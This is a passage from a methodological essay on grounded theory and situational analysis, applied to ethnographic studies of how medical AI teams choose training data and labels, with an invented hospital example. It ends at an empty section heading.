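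Corbin and Strauss would not give up the proposition after one such case. In their example, a researcher hypothesises that nurses comfort cancer patients in pain, then sees a nurse who doesn't. The researcher should find out why, because the incident may only reveal another condition. This is sensible because behaviour varies with circumstances, but it also lets researchers keep almost any proposition by adding conditions. The ethnographer could decide that wrists are a special case, then that the wrist team has an unusual manager, and so on. One precaution is to record in a memo, before the visit, which result would count against the proposition.

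Getting access can also make theoretical sampling difficult. Charmaz notes that researchers who go back for missing data may need fresh permission and have to maintain relationships with the people involved, though textbooks make this sound like a quick trip. Ethics committees want to know in advance whom a researcher will interview, which a grounded theorist can't know, so Charmaz advises asking at the outset for approval of a second and perhaps a third round of interviews and observations. She also warns that sampling before there is a category worth developing can lead researchers to settle on trite categories or close them too early.

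Researchers can also return to the same people for this purpose. Charmaz describes how Cheryl and Dan Albas explain their categories to participants late in a study and watch the reaction. They take bland agreement as a sign that a category has missed the core of the person's experience, and keep talking until they get something better. If Holt only nodded at the category "designing out disagreement", they would ask him what he thought was missing.

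The researcher stops when the categories are saturated, which Charmaz distinguishes from hearing the same thing repeatedly. Suppose the ethnographer watches five more teams drop a label in the week before training. The ethnographer still doesn't know whether teams ever restore a label afterwards, or what happens when a senior radiologist objects. The category still lacks those properties because the ethnographer keeps looking in the same kind of place. No test shows when a category is saturated, and in companies the schedule often determines when fieldwork ends. Graetsch and colleagues planned their six weeks in advance so that they could observe three of the two-week cycles many software teams use, without asking too much of a commercial team.

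### The dispute over forcing

Glaser thought that Strauss and Corbin had ruined the method. In his 1992 book he charged that researchers who use axial coding and the paradigm force categories onto the data instead of letting them emerge. He thought a researcher should arrive without a precise question, in a state of "abstract wonderment" about what is going on, and shouldn't read the literature on the subject first. Glaser (2004) describes a classic grounded theory as a set of integrated conceptual hypotheses about an area of life.

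The disagreement goes back to the book that Glaser and Strauss wrote together. As Kelle shows, *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* told researchers to ignore the existing literature so that it wouldn't contaminate their categories. But it also said that nobody approaches reality as a blank slate, and that a researcher needs a perspective to see what is relevant. Glaser and Strauss later tried to reconcile these statements in different ways. Glaser offered 18 families of "theoretical codes", general ideas for connecting other codes, such as degree, strategy or cause. He let researchers pick whichever ones suited their data, whereas Strauss offered one scheme for everyone.

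Glaser would reject the table of conditions, actions and consequences in the hospital example. *The Coding Process and Its Challenges* sets out the classic sequence, from line-by-line open coding to a core category and then selective coding around it, with no axial step. He would probably have objected earlier, since an ethnographer who comes to study decisions about labels has already decided what matters. With more open-minded coding, the team's main concern might be keeping busy radiologists willing to help. Amin's impatience and Holt's "Fine" would fit this well. Dropping the label would then be one of several favours to the radiologists, alongside shorter meetings and fewer images to read.

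Strauss and Corbin did not think they were imposing answers. In their procedure every concept is provisional. The researcher keeps it only if it turns up repeatedly in the data, or is absent where one would expect it, and must otherwise drop it, however attractive it is. In the fourth edition of *Basics of Qualitative Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 2015), which Corbin revised after Strauss's death, she explains that she separates the steps for teaching, and that in practice analysts notice relationships while they are still breaking the data down. She also complains that novices want a formula. In *Taking an Analytic Journey*, Corbin recalls the belief, common when she began her doctorate in 1976, that theory is embedded in the data and will emerge if a researcher looks hard enough. On her account of the method, the hospital table is a list of things to find out, and filling every cell and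 stopping there would be a misuse of it.

Kelle thinks Glaser's charge is exaggerated but has some merit. The paradigm comes from American pragmatism and suits researchers who explain social life through what individuals do. It might not suit someone who wanted to explain the dropped label by how hospitals compete for funding. But its idea of action is general enough to fit many theories, and it gives beginners a structure to work with. Kelle calls Glaser's own list a "hotchpotch" that novices will struggle to use and experts won't need. The list even contains much of what Glaser objected to. Its best-known family, the "Six Cs", includes conditions and consequences, so a follower of Glaser could end up with nearly the same table if the data led to it.

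It is hard to tell from outside how Graetsch and colleagues arrived at the category of technical debt. They are software researchers, and software engineers had been using the term since 1992. They may have seen the category because the team's work was full of technical debt, because they already had a name for it, or both. Kelle argues that all observation depends on prior ideas, and that saying a theory emerged from the data can protect it from criticism by implying that a researcher who followed the right method can't have gone wrong. This seems right, and readers can at least check a scheme that an ethnographer admits to having used.

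In the invented case, the scheme's "consequences" heading is useful because it prompts the ethnographer to ask what the third radiologist will do with the unclear images, a question nobody discussed at the meeting. The "conditions" heading can mislead the ethnographer into entering Friday's deadline as a cause, although Amin had rejected a rule before anyone mentioned the deadline.

Charmaz's alternative has two main phases and no set scheme. In initial coding, the researcher stays close to the words and actions in the data, much as in open coding. In focused coding, the researcher tries the most telling or frequent codes on larger amounts of data. Charmaz used the code "identifying moment" for moments when a remark shows sick people how others now see them. The code began with a retired professor who blamed budget cuts for the end of his teaching, but whose wife told Charmaz that he could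 no longer speak well enough. Years later, an assistant in a care home pointed out one resident as "one of the smart ones". That resident looked proud, and six others in wheelchairs hung their heads. Charmaz first applied the code only to painful moments, but widened it as she found positive ones.

Charmaz would also treat "cannot tell" as a phrase whose meaning the researcher has to discover. She keeps participants' own terms as codes, which grounded theorists call in vivo codes, but doesn't assume that everyone means the same by them. Holt takes "cannot tell" to be what a doctor says before ordering another scan, while Amin takes it as a complaint about the picture. After interviews with both, a focused code might be "losing a way to say you don't know", and the ethnographer would look for the same loss elsewhere, perhaps among junior doctors whose report form has no box for doubt. The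 resulting theory would be more about what radiologists can admit than about deadlines. Charmaz leaves open whether axial coding helps or hinders. At worst, she writes, it casts a "technological overlay" on the data, but researchers who prefer a preset structure may welcome it.

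## How are situational maps drawn, and can they handle data and models?

The codes for the invented labelling meeting all name actions, nearly all of them performed by four people in one room. A situational analyst begins by listing whatever matters in the situation, inside or outside the room, and then asks how the items relate. Clarke's three kinds of map are the situational map, the social worlds/arenas map and the positional map. The same techniques are sometimes counted as four or five kinds. Clarke and colleagues list relational maps as a fourth, and Knopp (2021), in *Mapping Temporalities and Processes With Situational Analysis*, counts five by also separating the untidy and tidy versions of the situational map.

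### The situational map

The first version is deliberately untidy, and Clarke calls it the messy map. The researcher writes the names of elements all over a sheet of paper, mixing people, machines and slogans. In the definition that Knopp quotes, the map covers the situation "as framed by those in it and by the analyst", so it can include elements that nobody in the hospital mentions.

Bibbert reports that Clarke, Friese and Washburn exclude codes from this map as too analytical, because codes are not "given" in the situation. The "cannot tell" label therefore goes on the map, but the category "taking doubt out of the schema" does not. Offenberger (2023) observes in *Situational Analysis as a Traveling Concept* that the method's textbooks leave the role of coding somewhat unclear.

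Next, the researcher sorts the elements into a table. Clarke's template has separate rows for individual people, groups, nonhuman things, implicated actors and the ways people talk about each of them. It also has rows for politics and money, time, place and the main disputes. If a row is empty, the researcher knows to look for elements of that kind. Here is a shortened version for the invented hospital, with 15 elements.

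| Category | Elements (invented) |
|---|---|
| Human | Lena; Dr Amin; Dr Holt; Marcus |
| Nonhuman | The dataset; the labelling software; the "cannot tell" label; the model; the rented computing time |
| Discursive | The hospital's slogan, "No urgent patient waits"; the belief that every image has one right answer; the saying that a model "can't learn a shrug" |
| Implicated | Patients with unclear X-rays; the third radiologist; the emergency doctors who will use the model's list |

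Several of these are missing from the field note. The ethnographer might have seen the slogan on a poster, learned about the software by watching Amin use it, and found the computing time on an invoice. Sorting the items already takes some judgement. The third radiologist works on the project and could go in the first row, but the team handed over the unclear images without asking, so "implicated" fits better. "Cannot tell" is nonhuman because it is an item in a software menu, but two doctors use the phrase differently, so it could equally go under "discursive".

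### Questioning each element against the others

The researcher then does the relational analysis, usually on copies of the messy map. On the first copy, the researcher picks one element, draws lines from it to the others and asks what each line stands for. The next copy starts from another element. A map with *n* elements has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 15 elements in the table make 105 pairs, and 20 elements would make 190.

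Nobody writes all 190 memos, and there is little published advice on choosing which ones to write. Clarke, Friese and Washburn tell researchers to "work systematically", to be "provocative" and to follow up unexpected relations, which Bibbert regards as little more than general exhortation. Knopp suggests tracing particular elements if the research question is about them. Markham, in *Situational Mapping*, recommends going over the map repeatedly, with a new question each time, such as who has power and who doesn't, or how the people involved feel. She expects to produce a lot of material that she never uses.

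For a study of decisions before training, a sensible filter is whether the decision might have gone differently if the relation had been different. The line between the hospital's slogan and its computing invoice probably fails this test. The ethnographer might work out these three relations in memos, all invented:

> **"Cannot tell" and the labelling software.** The software allows one label per image. Holt wants to say "scan this patient again" and Amin wants to say "this picture is blurred", but the only button for either is "Cannot tell". With two buttons they might still disagree, but the team would see what they disagreed about. Who can change the menu, and did anyone ask?

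> **The dataset and the patients with unclear X-rays.** Lena's slide showed that the two doctors disagreed on 31 of 200 images. Images that both doctors labelled "cannot tell" count as agreements, so they aren't among the 31. How many of these images are there? They are the best argument for keeping the label, and nobody mentioned them on Tuesday. I need to get the full table from Lena.

> **The third radiologist and the rented computing time.** Lena says the training set has 4,000 images. At the sample's rate of 26 in 200, about 520 will be unclear and need a verdict before the rental starts on Friday. Has anyone checked that the third radiologist is free? Someone with 520 images to judge in three days may start giving the same answer every time.

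These memos change the meaning of some of the earlier codes. "Using one label in two ways" made the difference between Amin and Holt look like personal habit, but the software may have contributed. With "Counting disagreements", the ethnographer accepted Lena's count without questioning it. "Handing the doubt to someone else" was accurate but didn't show how much doubt was handed over. So far the ethnographer has better questions but no answers, and could ask the first question only after watching Amin at the screen, because mapping can't make up for material that nobody collected.

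### Groups and positions

A social world, in Strauss's sense, is a group of people committed to a shared activity, with their own ways of talking about it. They may have different employers. An arena is where people from several worlds meet and argue over something they all care about. The researcher draws the worlds on the map as circles around or inside the arena and notes what each is committed to.

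In the invented case, the arena is the automatic reading of chest X-rays at the hospital. The radiologists are committed to reading images correctly, the data scientists to building a model that scores well, and the managers to shortening queues within the budget. Emergency medicine overlaps with radiology. The company that sells the labelling software is at the edge of the arena, because it supplies the menu but sends nobody to the meetings.

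The ethnographer has to decide whether the radiologists belong in one circle. Suppose Holt reads images for the emergency department, whose patients are still in the building and can have another scan within the hour. Amin reads for outpatient clinics, whose patients have gone home. Answering "cannot tell" then causes Holt little trouble, but for Amin it means calling someone back to the hospital. If this is why they use the label differently, other radiologists in the two groups should differ in the same way, which the ethnographer can check.

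A map like this is manageable for one hospital. Engdahl considered making one for AI research but decided against it, because social worlds have no clear boundaries, people belong to several at once, and smaller worlds split off from larger ones. A full map would have had to include academic laboratories, corporate research groups, open-source communities and the annotators whom few people see. He chose to follow particular kinds of joint work instead of attempting "a comprehensive cartography".

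The positional map charts what people argue about, with a disputed matter on each axis. The researcher enters every position found in the data but leaves off the names, since one person may hold several positions. In the invented case, the horizontal axis shows how much of the doctors' doubt the labels should keep, and the vertical axis shows how long training may be delayed to get better labels. Clarke's axes are continuous, but four boxes are enough here.

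| | Labels should keep little doubt | Labels should keep a lot of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Training can wait** | Discuss each image until the doctors agree | Write a rule for using "cannot tell", then label the images again |
| **Training starts on Friday** | Drop "cannot tell" and let a third radiologist decide | *Nobody takes this position* |

The ethnographer heard the first position in an interview with the head of radiology and the others at the meeting. Lena took two of them within a few minutes: she first suggested a rule, then said that a model can't learn a shrug. A chart of people would have had to place her between those two positions, even though she never took a middle position.

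The empty box is the most interesting one. The team could have started on Friday and left the doubt in, with no extra labelling. The model could have learned "cannot tell" as a third answer, with the inconsistencies left in. Lena could also have entered an image as half likely to show pneumonia when one doctor saw it and the other didn't. The box may be empty because she knows that this works badly with so few images, because nobody thought of it as they all believed that every image has one right answer, or because someone suggested it on a day when the ethnographer was elsewhere. Each of these possibilities is worth asking about.

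The researcher's choice of axes, however, determines which gaps can appear. If one axis were how much patients should know about the model, a different box might be empty, perhaps the one for telling patients that no doctor could read their X-ray.

### Taking a dataset apart

The dataset is one of 15 entries on the situational map, and Bibbert objects to treating technical things this way. He starts from Mathar's complaint that Clarke's method establishes which elements exist and then how they relate, but not how something became an element. In 2018 Clarke, Friese and Washburn conceded that elements are "ultimately unstable". Bibbert reads them as applying this to groups of people but not to material objects.

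He takes an example from their own book, in which salmon appears on a map three times: as something the rich own, as ordinary people's food and as the noblest of fish. The analysis covers these three ways of talking about salmon but leaves the fish itself unexamined. A researcher could easily do the same with the hospital's dataset, recording that managers might discuss it as an asset, lawyers as a privacy risk and Lena as ground truth, but not asking what the dataset consists of. Bibbert also finds Clarke inconsistent about people and things. She argued that whether something, such as a foetus, counts as human can depend on the social world, yet her ordered map has researchers sort human from nonhuman elements before the analysis begins.

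His remedy comes from the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage, in their work, is an arrangement of different parts that together produce something and hold together only for a time. Bibbert treats the situation as an assemblage, each element in it as a smaller one, and the parts of each element, which he calls modules, as smaller ones still. The researcher sets aside the impression that the element is a single thing and lists its modules. (He calls this step "n − 1", the 1 being the unity that the researcher subtracts. It has nothing to do with counting pairs.)

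The analysis also uses the ideas of capacities and internal limits. A capacity is what a thing can do in contact with something else. A knife's sharpness is a property, but its ability to cut is a capacity because it needs something to cut. An internal limit is how far a thing can vary before it becomes a different kind of thing. Bibbert tried these ideas on hyper-realistic sex dolls, using 11 online shops, observations at a trade fair and interviews with people who live with the dolls. The dolls varied a great deal in size, face and fittings, but he identified three capacities that every such doll needs. He defines the product by these capacities rather than by what most dolls look like.

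He offers five questions for this kind of analysis, which also work for a dataset.

| Bibbert's question, shortened | The hospital's dataset (invented) |
|---|---|
| Which parts carry its properties? | Blur belongs to the image files, and the number of possible verdicts to the list of labels |
| Which parts do all examples have? | Images, labels and a file that links each image to its label; the wrist team's dataset has these too |
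| Which parts could it lose and still count as one? | Patients' ages, scan dates, the "cannot tell" label |
| What capacities do the parts produce? | It can train a model and test one |
| What else do these capacities require? | A training program that accepts the labels, computing time, and radiologists whose verdicts the hospital trusts |

The hospital still has a dataset of labelled chest X-rays without the "cannot tell" label, whereas without the linking file it would have only a folder of pictures and a list of words. This may help explain why Lena could delete the label in a moment and why nobody thought the reason worth recording, since the team could still use the dataset for everything it wanted on Friday. But the team could no longer use it to train a model that sets unreadable images aside for a doctor, which nobody had planned to do. That loss is hard to notice on a map where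 the dataset is a single entry.

"The model" might need the same treatment. Bibbert cites Schwertel's study of deep brain stimulation, a term that covers a therapy, an operation and a set of electronics. When Lena talks about the model, she may mean a file of numbers, while Marcus may mean the product the hospital will install.

Taking things apart has no natural stopping point, since an X-ray image depends on a detector, the detector on a technician's settings, and so on. Bibbert therefore recommends staying at the level of the situation and zooming in only when the research question calls for it. His method has a more serious gap for anyone studying design decisions, because a list of necessary capacities covers what a chest X-ray dataset must be able to do, but not who decided that or when. Mathar wanted to know how elements come about, and for a dataset that largely means studying its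 past through old drafts, minutes and interviews. The five questions are still useful, with or without the philosophy, because Clarke's maps don't require a researcher to ask what a dataset is made of.

### Do things act?

Situational analysts also have to decide how active a role to give the things on their maps. The best-known radical answer is actor-network theory, developed by Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and other sociologists of science. It treats anything that makes a difference to what happens as an actor, including microbes, door-closers and computer code. Engdahl recalls that Latour compared sociologists who see objects as passive to the American gun lobby, whose slogan is that guns don't kill people, people do. An actor-network theorist would say that the labelling software took part in Tuesday's decision, just as Marcus did.

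Clarke moved partly towards this view by putting people and things on the same map. According to Bibbert, she noted that human and nonhuman agency might differ but explicitly left the matter unexplored. Her ordered maps have since been criticised for implicitly putting people first.

Engdahl relaxes the boundary between humans and objects while "retaining human primacy in analysis". He bases this on Mead, who held that an object resists when someone handles it and so affects what they do next. Mead's example is an engineer building a bridge, who is "talking to nature" and gets an answer in stresses and strains. The exchange is unequal because the bridge can't take the engineer's point of view. Engdahl therefore starts from how people define their situation, then looks for the datasets, sensors and tools that make that definition workable.

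In the hospital, he might start from Lena's remark that the model can't learn a shrug and find out what her training program does when "cannot tell" is left in. An error that stops the program would mean that it influenced the decision, but if it runs normally, Lena's objection must have had another source.

He also warns against reducing technology to the human decisions that went into it. The programmer who wrote the one-label rule, for example, presumably never thought about radiologists with two kinds of doubt, so nobody intended its effect on Amin and Holt.

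Engdahl's approach seems more practical for studying decisions, because software can remove an option but can't be interviewed about why the team accepted that. AI agents that design experiments are a harder case because they also write out reasons for their actions. They would go in the nonhuman row of Clarke's ordered map, although they do work Lena used to do. Engdahl's framework doesn't specify whether an agent's written reasons count as a definition of the situation.

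### Scaling up with software

Mapping by hand suits one team with a few months of notes. The sociologist Noortje Marres wanted to study situations through much larger collections of online material. *For a situational analytics* (Marres, 2020) describes a pilot study of YouTube videos showing self-driving cars on the road, which she conducted with colleagues at the University of Siegen in 2017 and 2018. They asked whether such videos let viewers judge the technology in ordinary street life, including any disruption it caused.

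The group first spent a few days watching 15 videos together. On sticky notes, they listed the objects, people, ideas and values that each video brought in, loosely following Clarke's first step. They sorted the videos into three types:

- **Company demonstrations** did the most to portray the surroundings, with cyclists and named streets, but one viewer found everything in them clearly scripted.
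- **Drivers' own tests**, mostly of Teslas on Autopilot, concentrated on the car. One viewer summed them up as "talking to self, in the fog".
- **Sightings from the street** produced notes such as "clumps of people on sidewalk", but also "people don't notice the vehicle".

The group then worked at a larger scale, extracting links to about 4,000 YouTube videos from six months of tweets about self-driving cars. They compiled a lexicon of terms for the road environment, such as "traffic light", and for business, such as "invest", and used a script to search the videos' written descriptions for these terms. Descriptions in the "test" category had a proportionally wider range of road terms than those in the "demo" category. Marres tentatively concludes that test videos are better at placing the technology in a social setting.

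This result is hard to reconcile with the first step, in which viewers thought that the companies' demonstrations portrayed the surroundings most and drivers' tests remarkably little. The script could only search what people had written under their videos, and assigned genres by keyword, so the two results may not measure the same thing. Mapping a large AI company's code archive this way would raise a similar problem, because counting the word "label" in 4,000 messages wouldn't show which of them recorded a change to a label.

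Marres also criticises Clarke's method itself, and this criticism matters more for studies of AI teams. Clarke assumes that a researcher will find situations with reasonably clear boundaries, and that the infrastructure can often stay in the background, like electricity on a hospital ward. In the video study, the infrastructure helped to draw the boundary, because the links came from Twitter, whose users had already selected which street tests the researchers would see. Marres concludes that analysts have to set the limits of a situation deliberately and say what counts as relevant. An ethnographer who reconstructed the label decision from the hospital's chat channel would have the same problem, since any radiologist who never uses the channel would be missing from the map.

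### Maps and time

A map of Tuesday's meeting, like the list of codes, loses the order of events. Amin's remark about arguing until Christmas and Marcus's Friday deadline become two items with a line between them.

Knopp objects more generally that although a map lets the researcher take in a complicated situation at a glance, it presents everything as simultaneous and hides how people bring about change step by step. Clarke had two ways of mapping history, and Knopp finds problems with both. A researcher can draw maps of two or more moments and compare them, which shows what changed but skips the period in which people changed it. Or the researcher can put a whole period on one map. Clarke did this with the controversies over modern contraceptives from 1915 to 1965, and fifty years of argument ended up looking like a single debate. In either case, the researcher has to explain the change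 in memos.

Knopp's solution is the flip map, named after the children's flip book. The first layer contains what was in place before the process began. For each new event or element, the researcher copies the last layer, adds the new item and draws lines to whatever made it possible. The researcher can then flip through the layers forwards or backwards, slowly or fast.

Knopp's example is a call to the Austrian police that lasted about two minutes, which he maps in 21 layers. The control room's screen shows the type of phone number, so the officer has some expectation of the caller before anyone speaks. The officer asks for the location first, partly because the police can still send a car if the line then goes dead. A list of street names is on the map but goes unused until the officer can't make out the name of the street. After several misunderstandings, the line goes dead. The officer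 rings back but finally refuses to send anyone, since the supposed offender has left and nobody is hurt. With layers, Knopp can show how the officer gradually comes to treat the caller as the problem, whereas a single map would show the street list, the dead line and the refusal all at once.

For the invented meeting, a flip map would put the rented computing time in the first layer, since the hospital had already paid for it. The layer with Amin's remark would have a line to the computing time only if the ethnographer found that Amin already knew the date. Lena's comment about the shrug might have a line to it two layers later, after Marcus has mentioned Friday and the room has gone silent. This would preserve the order that the codes lost, but it would take a lot of work, because an hour's meeting mapped as densely as the police call would need about 600 layers. Knopp recommends the technique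 for close study of particular processes and says that the maps rarely fit into a paper.

When a process lasts for months, researchers can redraw the picture less often. Dahlman, Gulbrandsen and Just (2021), in *Algorithms as organizational figuration*, took a similar approach, without Clarke's maps, in a Danish financial technology start-up. The company, which they call SusPens, wanted to move pension savings into sustainable investments. It was developing a machine learning tool to match company names so that it could screen portfolios for firms involved in fossil fuels, weapons or tobacco. Dahlman observed 31 meetings and workshops from April to December 2018. The data also included 11 interviews and 54 internal documents, some going back to the founders' first plans.

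They coded the material and put it in chronological order. Then they looked for what they call figurations, arrangements in which the role of each person, tool and purpose depends on the others. They told figurations apart using five questions from the literary theorist Kenneth Burke: what was done, where and when, who did it, by what means, and why. They found seven figurations, and the algorithm's role changed from one to the next.

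In the first, the Pragmatist, the founders had given up on starting a pension fund because it would have taken far too much capital, and were trying out technologies that might serve the same purpose. Three more arose from one incident around the public launch on 1 October 2018. The developers had got a 100% match in a test, but a second test showed that some matches were false. As staff retold the story, the algorithm was sometimes a Cheater that had fooled its makers, and sometimes a tool that the programmers, as Master Builders, could take back and correct. Once checked, it could become the company's Servant. The last three existed side by side after the launch. In Automation, the company sold automatic screening while its chief investment officer still checked results by hand. In Junk, poor data limited what the company could offer. Some employees feared that the company was turning into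 an Empty Shell, which made money but had lost sight of its original aim.

A single situational map would have shown "the algorithm" only once. By redrawing the arrangement, Dahlman and colleagues show that the algorithm was the obstacle in one version of events and the selling point in another, sometimes in the same month. This answers part of Knopp's objection. But seven figurations in roughly two years are still snapshots, and the explanation of how one changed into another comes from the surrounding narrative. The researchers also chose the names themselves, and they might have found five figurations or ten if they had asked different questions from Burke's.

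The order matters particularly for the decision about what the tool should screen for. One employee, who had joined because the pension "would be good for a lot of things", told the researchers that the company had since moved towards climate, which was easier to measure and report. Criteria such as human rights and women in management were harder to add without reducing the return. "Sustainability" would have appeared on a map of the company at any time in those two years, but by this employee's account its meaning had narrowed by the end.

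## How do teams decide what goes into their training data and labels?

Patients' medical histories, like the pension start-up's idea of sustainability, can lose something when a company turns them into data. In *Torquing patients into data*, Avlona and Shklovski (2024) studied how experts at a health-technology start-up in western Europe handled patients' records. The company ran a platform that matched patients with clinical trials and experimental drugs. Patients who had run out of ordinary treatments could search it for free, and drug companies paid for suitable recruits. Avlona talked to staff online from February 2022, then spent four weeks at the headquarters in May and June, attending meetings and sitting with teams. The two researchers interviewed 13 experts for an average of 65 minutes each.

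Patients uploaded their own documents, but after years of illness they had many diagnoses and reports and couldn't know which ones the platform needed. Employees with medical training, called patient navigators, phoned and emailed them to ask about mutations, earlier treatments and willingness to travel. They also helped each patient choose and present the information that might fit a trial. Avlona and Shklovski call this "torquing", Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's term for the way people have to twist complicated lives to fit official categories.

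A navigator and a patient had already decided which parts of the patient's life would become data before the company's annotators structured a record for the matching algorithm. The head of engineering said that the navigators "clean the data effectively". Avlona and Shklovski think this understates their work, since navigators also had to judge unclear cases and work within the rules on unregistered drugs.

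Avlona and Shklovski started with 350 open codes, then used axial and selective coding to concentrate on practices of care. They don't list the codes, so readers can't follow how they got from 350 codes to a few concepts. The coding seems to have helped most in comparing colleagues. Annotators trained in both pharmacy and computing kept thinking about the patient behind the record, while staff with only a computing background talked more about accuracy and treated the patient as one more source to verify.

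The researchers used Clarke's maps to separate the company's data work into kinds of expertise, tools and infrastructure. They did not publish any of the maps, so readers cannot easily tell which relations the researchers found by mapping and which they already knew from the interviews.

The theory of care comes from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who distinguishes noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and the recipient's response. Avlona and Shklovski used it to interpret arguments that might otherwise look purely technical. Some experts wanted any physician with the right codes to be able to open a patient's file, partly so that more professionals could check the data. A colleague who had worked in pharmacy objected that patients sometimes want to keep things from particular professionals. By this colleague's account, such discussions ended with a design that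 protected patients better. The experts' professional backgrounds explain the change better than data protection law does, because they could disagree about access that the law allowed.

The study leaves out Tronto's last stage, however. The researchers interviewed staff but not patients, so patients are implicated actors here, and the study doesn't show whether they felt cared for. Nearly all the quotations from navigators are also attributed to a single interviewee. Because employees kept calling the company "patient-centric", Avlona added a question about the word to every interview. Adding a question based on an idea from the field is good grounded theory practice, but the question also invited 13 people to talk about how much they cared. With a different theory, the researchers could have coded the same phone calls as recruitment for paying clients.

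### Five influences on the schema

Avlona and Shklovski also took part in a larger study of the choices that come before annotation, *Ground Truth Or Dare* (Zając, Avlona and colleagues, 2023), which followed three organisations. The first was a project by a university, a business and public hospitals to build software that puts urgent chest X-rays first. The second was a large technology company working on cancer imaging. The third was a mid-size start-up that paired patients with clinical trials. It is almost certainly the start-up discussed above, because the description, the months on site and the number of interviewees all match, so the two papers are not independent evidence. *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI* (Zając, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reprints the 2023 paper in full.

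The researchers combined about 50 hours of observation with interviews, emails, reports and drafts of the schema. They report 46 participants, but their list has 47 entries because two people share the number 21. They first coded the material line by line, producing 850 codes, and grouped these into themes while drawing maps of the people, technologies and ways of talking in each organisation. They then used axial coding to turn the themes into broader dimensions, which they checked against the codes and maps until five factors remained. As in the start-up study, they published none of the maps.

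The X-ray project resembles the invented hospital team, but its decisions are real, and it supplies an example for every factor.

| Factor | What the X-ray project did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory constraints | Collected only images and their written reports, without the links between a patient's successive images | Radiologists lost the sequence of images they would normally consult |
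| Context of creation and use | Drafted the schema from one northern European country's data | The draft missed conditions that matter in an East African country where doctors might use the software |
| Commercial and operational pressures | Capped the number of images that experienced radiologists would label | The schema could contain fewer separate labels |
| Epistemic differences (what data scientists and doctors count as knowledge) | Hid each patient's background from the radiologists who labelled the images | At least one radiologist made up a background in order to interpret the image |
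| Limits of labelling | Had doctors try out the labelling on ordinary screens, some with touchpads | Doctors expected to miss small changes and marked findings imprecisely |

The cap on images limited the labels because a team needs enough examples of each finding to measure how well a model detects it. An engineer on the project compared its budget with that of a competitor, which had 127 findings and more than 100 radiologists. Three radiologists had read each of the competitor's 800,000 images, for a total of about 2.4 million readings, far more than the project could manage.

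The team could repair some early choices more easily than others. Doctors from the East African country helped add missing conditions to the schema, but the images still came from one country, so the team struggled to find enough examples of those conditions. One doctor there had never seen a case of cystic fibrosis in ten years of practice, although the textbooks covered it extensively. Other gaps could not be repaired because the team had already negotiated and collected its data by the time the medical experts explained that important information was missing.

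The choice of labels also depended on the software's intended use. A radiologist saw little point in software that detects a large mass in the lung, because doctors can easily see one. A data scientist replied that the label would still be useful if the software were used to choose which image a doctor should look at first. They had different products in mind, and the team couldn't decide on the label without deciding what the software was for.

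The data scientists had a reasonable purpose in hiding the patient's background. They wanted to know what was in the image, and feared that a radiologist who knew the history would look only for what it suggested. A model given only images may also be unable to learn a label that depends on the history. But radiologists don't normally work without the history. One compared the task to showing a surgeon a patient's scars and asking which operation had caused them. The project also asked doctors to rate a patient's general state on a three-point scale from a single X-ray. One doctor assumed the worst possible case, and another went by "gut feeling". The data scientists got ratings in the format they wanted, but two doctors could mean different things by the same rating.

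A radiologist who had included some normal images in the trial labelling set found none that the participants had marked as normal. They may have overlooked the button, but a senior colleague thought it more likely that people expect a set of images for labelling to be full of findings, and report too much to be on the safe side. It is to the researchers' credit that they report both explanations, since some of them had designed the labelling software.

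Zając and colleagues conclude that data scientists had the first say, because everyone understood the datasets as material for building AI. The evidence for this is uneven. The researchers watched doctors and data scientists negotiate only in the X-ray project, and for the other two organisations they relied on interviews after the event. Calling three of the factors "external" also sits oddly with Clarke's maps, which put such conditions inside the situation. (Whether the factors caused the decisions is a separate question.)

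### Choosing whose judgement to trust

A Scandinavian company gave its developers more freedom than the X-ray team seems to have had. Henriksen and Bechmann (2020), in *Building truths in AI*, observed and interviewed employees who were applying AI to healthcare. They identified five "truth practices", ways of interpreting data in layers until a model has something definite to predict. In all five, people found it difficult to turn vague patient conditions into one firm truth. Henriksen and Bechmann argue that the work shifted from seeking a more accurate truth to reinventing the existing one, and healthcare practice along with it. Developers were well placed to do this because they could help create the truth they had set out to find. The company also needed to settle on a truth before it could sell predictions.

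*Position* warns, citing Henriksen and Bechmann, that a model trained on the labels doctors already use may only reproduce current practice. But if developers replace those labels, they have to defend a definition of illness that differs from the doctors' own.

Högberg (2025), in *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, interviewed 15 medical AI researchers in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands about ground truth. Most worked at universities or other research organisations. Högberg also visited some of their laboratories, attended conferences, and coded the transcripts and notes by theme, following a grounded theory approach. The interviewees assessed a ground truth by whether it came from human judgement, how good the experts were, when they made the judgement, and technical features such as the mix of scanners.

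In the interviews, these qualities often conflict. A researcher whom Högberg calls Niclas, who was building models to predict breast cancer risk, preferred labels from university hospitals and cited studies in which one hospital was, in extreme cases, four times as accurate as another. But a model trained on data from the best hospitals learns only from their patients and machines. Hanna, another researcher, had images from a single hospital with one make of scanner, and worried that the model would recognise cancer only in images from that make. The large technology company in Zając's study also relied on a contract with one local hospital, which provided detailed, well-structured data that didn't represent the patients its products would eventually be used on.

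Timing matters because a disease may develop after the scan. Niclas's team gave less weight to what the radiologist had seen at screening than to whether the patient had cancer five years later. This lets the team catch cancers that the radiologist missed, which a model trained to copy the radiologist could not do. However, every usable image is at least five years old. In the invented hospital, Lena could similarly check the unclear X-rays against the patients' later diagnoses instead of asking a third radiologist, but she would need access to those records and would not have them by Friday.

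Human labels are slow to make and imperfect. One team recruited neurologists to paint the regions of the brain onto scans slice by slice, and a single brain could take a whole day. Another interviewee, Aksel, relied on diagnosis codes from medical registers. Aksel knew that some of the diagnoses were wrong, and thought doctors used about a hundred of the thousands of codes available. Aksel was open to synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, saying that the ground truth "is muddy anyway". Others were more doubtful. Synthetic data can add variety, but one researcher pointed out that it won't contain a brain anomaly that nobody knows about.

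Högberg thinks her interviewees reflected on these problems more than Henriksen and Bechmann's argument suggests. Johan, who was training a model to find anomalies in ultrasound images, said of a finding missing from a register that "it is still assumptions you need to make". Högberg describes the researchers as partly hostages to hospitals, equipment and medical classifications, whereas Henriksen and Bechmann describe developers in a favourable position. The settings may account for much of the difference, because a company selling a product can change what the product predicts, while a researcher using a national register has to take the codes as they are. The methods may also matter, because most of Högberg's evidence comes from interviews, and people who express doubts about their labels in an interview can still train models on them.

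### The annotators and their clients

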